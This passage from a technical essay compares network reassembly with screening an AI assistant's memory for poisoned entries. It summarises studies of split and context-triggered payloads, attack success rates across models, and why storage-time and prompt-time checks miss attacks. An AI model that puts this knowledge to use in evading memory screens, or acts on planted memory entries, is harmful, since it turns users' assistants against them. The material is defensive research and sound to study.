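A screen that compares new entries with old ones must store more data as the memory grows. An attacker who can cause many writes could fill that storage, just as an attacker can fill a network reassembly buffer with incomplete fragments. Per-source limits are a natural response. Timeouts are less useful here, because a host discards an incomplete set of fragments after seconds, while two memory entries written months apart can still appear in the same prompt.

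Discarding some experiences can be enough to change an assistant's behaviour. Pan and colleagues gave the assistant the same pool of genuine experiences in two conditions and had it keep the same number in each, changing only which ones it kept. With the unfavourable selection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the attacker's preferred answer to 68.9 percent of the eligible questions. It kept to the correct behaviour on 28.8 percent, compared with 96.2 percent when it formed its memory from the whole pool. These figures are for the assistant's memory, not a screen's working records, but a screen that discards earlier entries could lose context in the same way.

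Discarding data at random, as in the 2005 reassembly design, is less attractive for an assistant's memory. TCP senders often retransmit lost data, but a user may never repeat a fact the assistant has forgotten.

Storing a short verdict with each entry takes less space than storing everything needed to judge the entry again. *MemGuard* (2026), a separate system from A-MemGuard, stores a checker's score, its confidence and any known conflicts alongside each experience. It outperformed the strongest earlier method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and more of the gain came from keeping the verdicts than from filtering once. The tests measured success at ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether stored verdicts stop attacks.

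### Publish tests with harmless controls

In six of the 27 tests in 1998, the correct response was no alert. Memory benchmarks need such controls even more, because a screen can always reduce attacks by rejecting more entries. The comparison by Gao and colleagues included a screen that rejects everything. It held attack success to 3.7 percent, lower than any real defence, but the assistant succeeded only 2.2 percent of the time on tasks that depended on a legitimate update to memory.

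Their main measure of accuracy would not reveal this problem in every defence, because it uses only the background entries, which the conflict check and the content filter admit without examining. A good control should therefore include harmless new information that changes an existing record, such as a colleague's new address. It should also include harmless groups of entries from one source, since a screen that looks for groups is most likely to raise false alarms on those.

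Repeating a test takes more care with a language model than with packets, because the model may answer the same prompt differently, while a host with fixed software usually reassembles the same fragments the same way. Gao and colleagues averaged five runs for this reason. Many of these studies also rely on a second model to decide whether an attack succeeded. Dash and colleagues checked a sample of these decisions by hand. Pan and colleagues compared their judge with two other models, which agreed with it on 93 to 95 percent of cases, but acknowledged that all three might share the same errors.

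### Decide what happens when the screen fails

When a judging model is overloaded or returns no usable answer, the designer of a memory screen has to choose between failing open and failing closed. If the screen fails open, it stores the entry, which remains unchecked in every later session that retrieves it. If it fails closed, it rejects the entry and the assistant forgets it. The screen that rejects everything shows how much an assistant can lose this way.

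Memory allows a middle course that a live connection does not, because few entries are needed immediately. The system can set an entry aside until the screen recovers. It can also let the assistant recall the entry but not act on it in sensitive matters, as MemLineage does with entries from outside sources.

A screen can also fail by approving something harmful, and deleting the entry afterwards may be too late. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested a filter that keeps revoked entries out of retrieval. The filter eliminated the unsafe action as long as the agent wrote nothing of its own. But when an agent had already made a bad decision and recorded its conclusion in a journal, later agents repeated the unsafe choice in 71.6, 79.5 and 83.1 percent of cases over three successive tasks, even with the filter on. The system's records showed the journal entry as valid, so the filter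 did not remove it.

Recovery therefore requires finding the entries derived from the bad one. The survey describes Zep Agent Skills, a system that links each part of a stored procedure to the past runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system hides the dependent procedures from search until they are repaired.

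## Why stored sentences have no single correct reassembly

Reassembly on a network has a correct result, the byte stream that the host passes to its application, though a monitor may reconstruct it wrongly. When a screen examines a new entry for an assistant's memory, no such result exists yet, because the entry will combine with different entries for different requests, and the user has not made those requests.

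### The contrast in symbols

Suppose host B receives TCP segments d₁, d₂, …, dₙ in that order, each with its data and the sequence number of its first byte. If P is B's reassembly policy, B's application receives

s = R(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, P)

where R is the process of reassembly and s is the byte stream. The sequence numbers show where the bytes belong, so P matters only where segments overlap. P has to describe everything B does with overlaps, since Aubard and colleagues found that rules for two segments often fail for three. A monitor that has P and the same segments can calculate s, whatever the application does next.

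For assistant memory, Yang and colleagues use this equation in MemoryDojo:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

- t is the number of the session.
- xₜ is the user's request in that session.
- Mₜ₋₁ is the content of the memory after the previous session.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the memory system's method of retrieval.
- cₜ is the text that ρ returns, which the model reads together with xₜ.

If we omit the session numbers, this is c = ρ(M, x), where M is the memory and x is the request. A screen at storage time may have all of M, but x comes in a later session, and M will also have changed by then. Unlike a set of segments, which gives one stream under a given policy, the same memory gives a different c for each kind of request.

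Dash and colleagues define retrieval as a function that takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries. Three entries have eight subsets, counting the empty one. A prompt also puts its entries in order, so there are 16 possible readings. The systems in MemoryDojo typically return between 5 and 20 items per search. Five entries can be chosen from 1,000 in about 8.25 trillion ways, and each choice can be ordered in 120 ways.

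### Three notes about a train

Suppose an assistant has saved three harmless notes about a traveller named Ana:

- Preference: "Ana prefers the 8:15 train."
- Timetable change: "The old 8:15 now leaves at 8:45, and a slower train leaves at 8:15."
- Booking habit: "Ana has the assistant book her preferred train without asking first."

Ana writes that she has to be in the office on Monday morning. The table gives a reasonable response for several selections of notes.

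| Notes in the prompt, in order | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Preference | suggest the 8:15 and ask whether to book it |
| Booking habit | ask which train she prefers |
| Preference, booking habit | book the 8:15, which is now the slower train |
| Preference, timetable change | suggest the 8:45 and ask whether to book it |
| Timetable change, preference | suggest the 8:15 and ask whether to book it |
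| Preference, timetable change, booking habit | book the 8:45 |
| Timetable change, preference, booking habit | book the 8:15 |

Unless the search returns both the preference and the booking habit, the assistant won't spend Ana's money without asking. If the search misses the timetable change, Ana may arrive late.

The order matters because "the 8:15" can mean two trains. When the preference comes first, "the 8:15" seems to mean the train that has since moved to 8:45. When the timetable change comes first, Ana seems to have chosen the slower train under the new timetable. Both readings are sensible, and a reader cannot tell from the notes which is right. By contrast, the segments "AT", "TA" and "CK" can be reassembled into "ATTACK" whatever order they arrive in.

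The notes that the search returns also depend on the request. If Ana asks when her train leaves, the search may leave out the booking habit, and if she asks for a soup recipe, it should return none of the three notes.

Experiments confirm that order affects real models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, gave small open models a question and the same five retrieved passages in different orders, with the answer in one of the passages. The models' answers varied substantially, even when the passage with the answer always came first. Training a model to answer consistently across orders raised its average accuracy from 45.7 to 52.3 percent in one case and from 48.1 to 50.3 percent in another. These models had about eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest models. However, *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*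 (2026) describes sensitivity to order as widely observed in text models and models that also take images. It adds that a new order can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer, so comparing answers alone can miss part of the effect.

### Measuring how entries act together

Gao and colleagues measured the joint effect of entries by removing them from the prompt. Let Δᵢ be the change in the response when they remove entry i, Δⱼ the change when they remove entry j, and Δᵢⱼ the change when they remove both. The interaction between the two entries is

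Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose the prompt contains only the notes on Ana's preference and booking habit, and a removal scores 1 if the assistant no longer books a train. Removing either note scores 1, and so does removing both. The interaction is the sum of the two individual scores minus the joint score, or 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. It would be 0 if the two notes contributed separately.

Gao and colleagues measured an average interaction of 0.176 for payloads divided among several entries. Removing all the parts together made 88.9 percent of the harmful responses harmless. But Ana's notes also interact strongly, so a high value shows only that entries depend on one another. The calculation also needs the request, the retrieved entries and the model's response, and a screen has none of these at storage time.

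They also measured how much a single entry's influence depends on the request. For entries designed to take effect only in a particular situation, removing the entry lowered the score for a harmful response by 0.414 when the request matched that situation. Their figures imply a drop of only about 0.17 under an ordinary request, so a screen that tested such an entry with one would underestimate its effect.

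### The cost of checking every combination

A screen could try to check all combinations of entries in advance, without knowing the later request. A set of n entries contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 1,000 entries contain 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples.

Even if the screen wrongly flagged only one harmless triple in a million, it would raise about 166 false alarms on a memory with nothing wrong in it. If the memory contained one harmful triple and the screen flagged it, someone would have to pick it out from about 167 alarms. At one second per triple, checking all the triples one after another would take more than five years.

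Checking only the new combinations each time the assistant saves an entry spreads out the work but does not reduce the total. The 1,001st entry forms 499,500 new triples with the first 1,000, so the screen would raise about one false alarm for every two entries saved. A memory ten times as large has about a thousand times as many triples.

Checking only pairs would take much less computation and, at the same error rate, would raise about one false alarm for every two full checks of the memory. But it would miss any effect that needs three entries, such as booking the 8:45 for Ana. A screen could also skip combinations of unrelated entries, such as a train preference and a soup recipe, but it would need a rule for which entries are related, and the retrieval system selects entries only when it has a request.

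Aubard and colleagues could test all 409 arrangements of three chunks because a chunk is a range of positions. Nobody has a complete list of the ways three sentences can affect one another.

### Rewritten entries and no last entry

Memory systems change the content they store, whereas a TCP sender that retransmits data keeps the same byte values and sequence numbers. Yang and colleagues write the storage step as Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the session record and U is whatever the system does with that record, such as extracting facts or merging entries. One of their five systems, A-MEM, can also revise old notes when new ones arrive, so a note may change after a screen has approved it.

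The storage step can also drop most of what it receives. In one test in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, agents submitted 358 records of their decisions to Graphiti through its normal process. Graphiti stored only 43 and marked 21 of those as superseded without being told to. Screening the 358 submissions would have meant checking a very different collection from the one in memory.

Memory also has no end marker like TCP's FIN message, which lets the host or a monitor tell whether any earlier data is missing. A fourth note about Ana, added months later, could change the result again.

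TCP is also designed to keep old data out of new connections. Under the standard edited by Eddy, a host that loses its record of the sequence numbers it was using should wait two minutes before sending new ones, so that old segments can disappear from the network. According to the standard, most current systems do not seem to need this wait. An assistant is supposed to combine old and new information, so no waiting period would help. In Yang and colleagues' longer runs, the assistant using Letta carried out the attacker's objective in about 15 percent of later tasks, and this share was no lower after more than 30 sessions.

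### A different model may read the same memory

When an operating system changes, developers can test it and write down its new reassembly policy, but a language model has no such short policy, and models can behave very differently from one another. Yang and colleagues tuned payloads for one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then tried them on three others. The table shows the share of later tasks in which the payload came back from memory and the share in which the assistant carried it out.

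| Model | Letta: came back | Letta: carried out | Memora: came back | Memora: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 72.2% | 46.3% | 92.8% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81.8% | 4.9% | 97.7% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 95.5% | 35.3% | 95.4% | 38.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100.0% | 15.1% | 96.5% | 31.7% |

Letta was more vulnerable than Memora with GPT-5.6-Luna, but with GPT-5.4-mini the assistant carried out the payload about ten times as often with Memora as with Letta. The researchers changed both the model that writes the memory and the model that reads it, so some of the difference may come from what each model stored. Either way, an operator who replaces the model but keeps the memory cannot rely on earlier verdicts about how the assistant would respond.

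### No signature and no unusual event

A NIDS can search for "phf" because the attack has to contain that string, but harmful memory entries need not share any wording. Dash and colleagues separate attacks with recognizable command patterns from "weak-signal" attacks, whose text has the same kind of meaning as legitimate content. The wording alone may therefore not show whether an entry is harmful. The same sentence describing the booking habit is useful if Ana asked for it and could cost her money if someone else planted it.

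Network monitors can at least raise an alert when two copies of a byte conflict, since correct TCP senders do not cause such conflicts. According to Aubard and colleagues, the most common overlap is a retransmission of the same data at the same position.

Notes in a memory normally complement one another. If a screen flagged every pair of notes that together led to an action neither would cause alone, it would flag Ana's preference and booking habit, along with many of the other combinations that make the memory useful.

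### A theoretical limit from 2023

The theory of filtering text by its meaning predates these memory tests. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters on what people send to a language model and what it returns. One of their arguments uses Rice's theorem, a result about what computers can calculate. Under the theorem, no general method can determine from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. A filter therefore cannot judge every program correctly by what it would do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

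They also gave an argument that works for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can encode its answer with any reversible code, the user may be able to decode it, and the filter must block the coded form of any forbidden answer. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in code, so the filter must block everything or allow everything. The proof covers only the model's output and assumes the model applies such codes without mistakes, which 2023 models often could not do.

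The 2023 argument about combinations is the closest to the memory problem. A user can collect answers that are acceptable separately and join them into something the filter would have blocked. Because the user does this outside the system, the filter never has all the pieces together. Assistant memory is easier to screen in this respect, because the model combines the entries in its own prompt, where a check can read them together.

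*Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) measured a narrower limit. It studied filters that screen documents as they enter a searchable collection, using only the documents and a set of reference queries. The best such filter caught 4.2 percent of coordinated attacks, while a check that could use the actual requests caught all of them, both with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Pathak and Sharma also proved a limit for this class of filters, though it does not cover filters that use the source of each document. The results come from document collections, so the percentages may not carry over to personal memory. Even so, they are more useful to a designer than the 2023 theorems, which rule out a perfect filter but do not show how good an imperfect one can be.

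### Networks were ambiguous too

One could object that network streams, like stored sentences, have no single correct reading, since the same overlapping segments can produce "ATTACK" on one host and "AT00CK" on another.

Network reassembly is not simple either, but the information a detection system lacks is about a host that already exists and can be tested, while a memory screen lacks information about a future request. IPv6 could also remove an ambiguity by banning overlapping fragments, but banning an assistant from combining notes would defeat much of the purpose of having a memory.

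The objection is stronger for what happens after reassembly. A monitor cannot determine from the correct byte stream alone how an application will interpret it. Paxson showed this with a zero byte that could hide "USER root". A monitor that tries to predict an application's actions has some of the same difficulty as a memory screen.

### Dates and other typed fields

Typed fields can restore some of the order that sentences lack. If each of Ana's notes had a date, the assistant could tell whether she stated her preference before or after the timetable change, and the notes' order in the prompt would matter less. A field that marks entries as withdrawn can also prevent errors. The filter in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* cut unsafe decisions from 44.2 percent of runs to none, though it did not catch conclusions that agents had already recorded.

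But dates do not determine which notes the search returns. If the search misses the note about the timetable change, the dates on the other two notes will not show that one is missing. Dates also do not show whether Ana, who liked the train at 8:15, will still want it at 8:45.

### Simulating later requests

A screen could also simulate the requests a user is likely to make, retrieve entries for each one and check those entries together. This avoids most of the useless combinations. If 10,000 simulated requests each returned five entries, they would cover at most 100,000 different triples, or 0.06 percent of those in a memory of 1,000 entries. These would probably include many of the combinations that matter, since people often repeat the same kinds of request.

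*MEMSAD* (2026) describes a simpler screen that uses past requests. It compares each new entry with a rolling history of what the user has asked and calculates

score = α × s_max + (1 − α) × s_mean

where s_max is the entry's similarity to the closest past request, s_mean is its average similarity to all of them, and α sets the balance between the two. The screen rejects entries whose scores are unusually high compared with those of harmless ones.

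This method's guarantee assumes that the later request is already in the history, in which case s_max is at least the entry's similarity to that request. The guarantee covers a trip Ana makes every Monday, but not the first holiday she plans. It also doesn't cover what several entries do together, because the method scores each entry separately.

Even a screen that predicts the request correctly can fail if the search is hard to predict. In MemoryDojo, Memora can use a language model to decide whether to search again, and it can add whole past sessions linked to the facts it finds. An entry can therefore reach the prompt through a link even when the search did not select it. The screen would also have to rerun its simulation as the memory changed, because a later entry can alter the result of any request.

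### Checking the finished prompt

A check run just before the model reads the prompt has to cover only one text, not millions of possible combinations, because the request, the selected entries, their order and the model are all fixed by then. This is also when a divided payload becomes dangerous. Gao and colleagues found that once all the parts had reached the prompt together, the payload influenced the response in 83.6 percent of cases.

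The check still has to judge meaning because there is no signature to search for, and it can interpret a prompt differently from the assistant's model. It also runs far more often than a screen at storage time. At the 1 percent false alarm rate in Pathak and Sharma's test, an assistant that handles 50 requests a day would have a false alarm about every other day.

A harmful entry can also slip past the check each time the system retrieves it, whereas rejecting it at storage would remove it for good. Suppose the check misses 1 percent of harmful prompts and the same entries come back in 100 sessions. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent. They probably would not be fully independent, since similar prompts tend to produce similar verdicts, but the check could still miss entries it had caught before.

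The prompt can also grow after the check. With an agent such as OpenClaw, memory entries may arrive during a task, along with web pages and tool output. The system must then either recheck the text after each addition, which slows the assistant down, or leave the later combinations unchecked.
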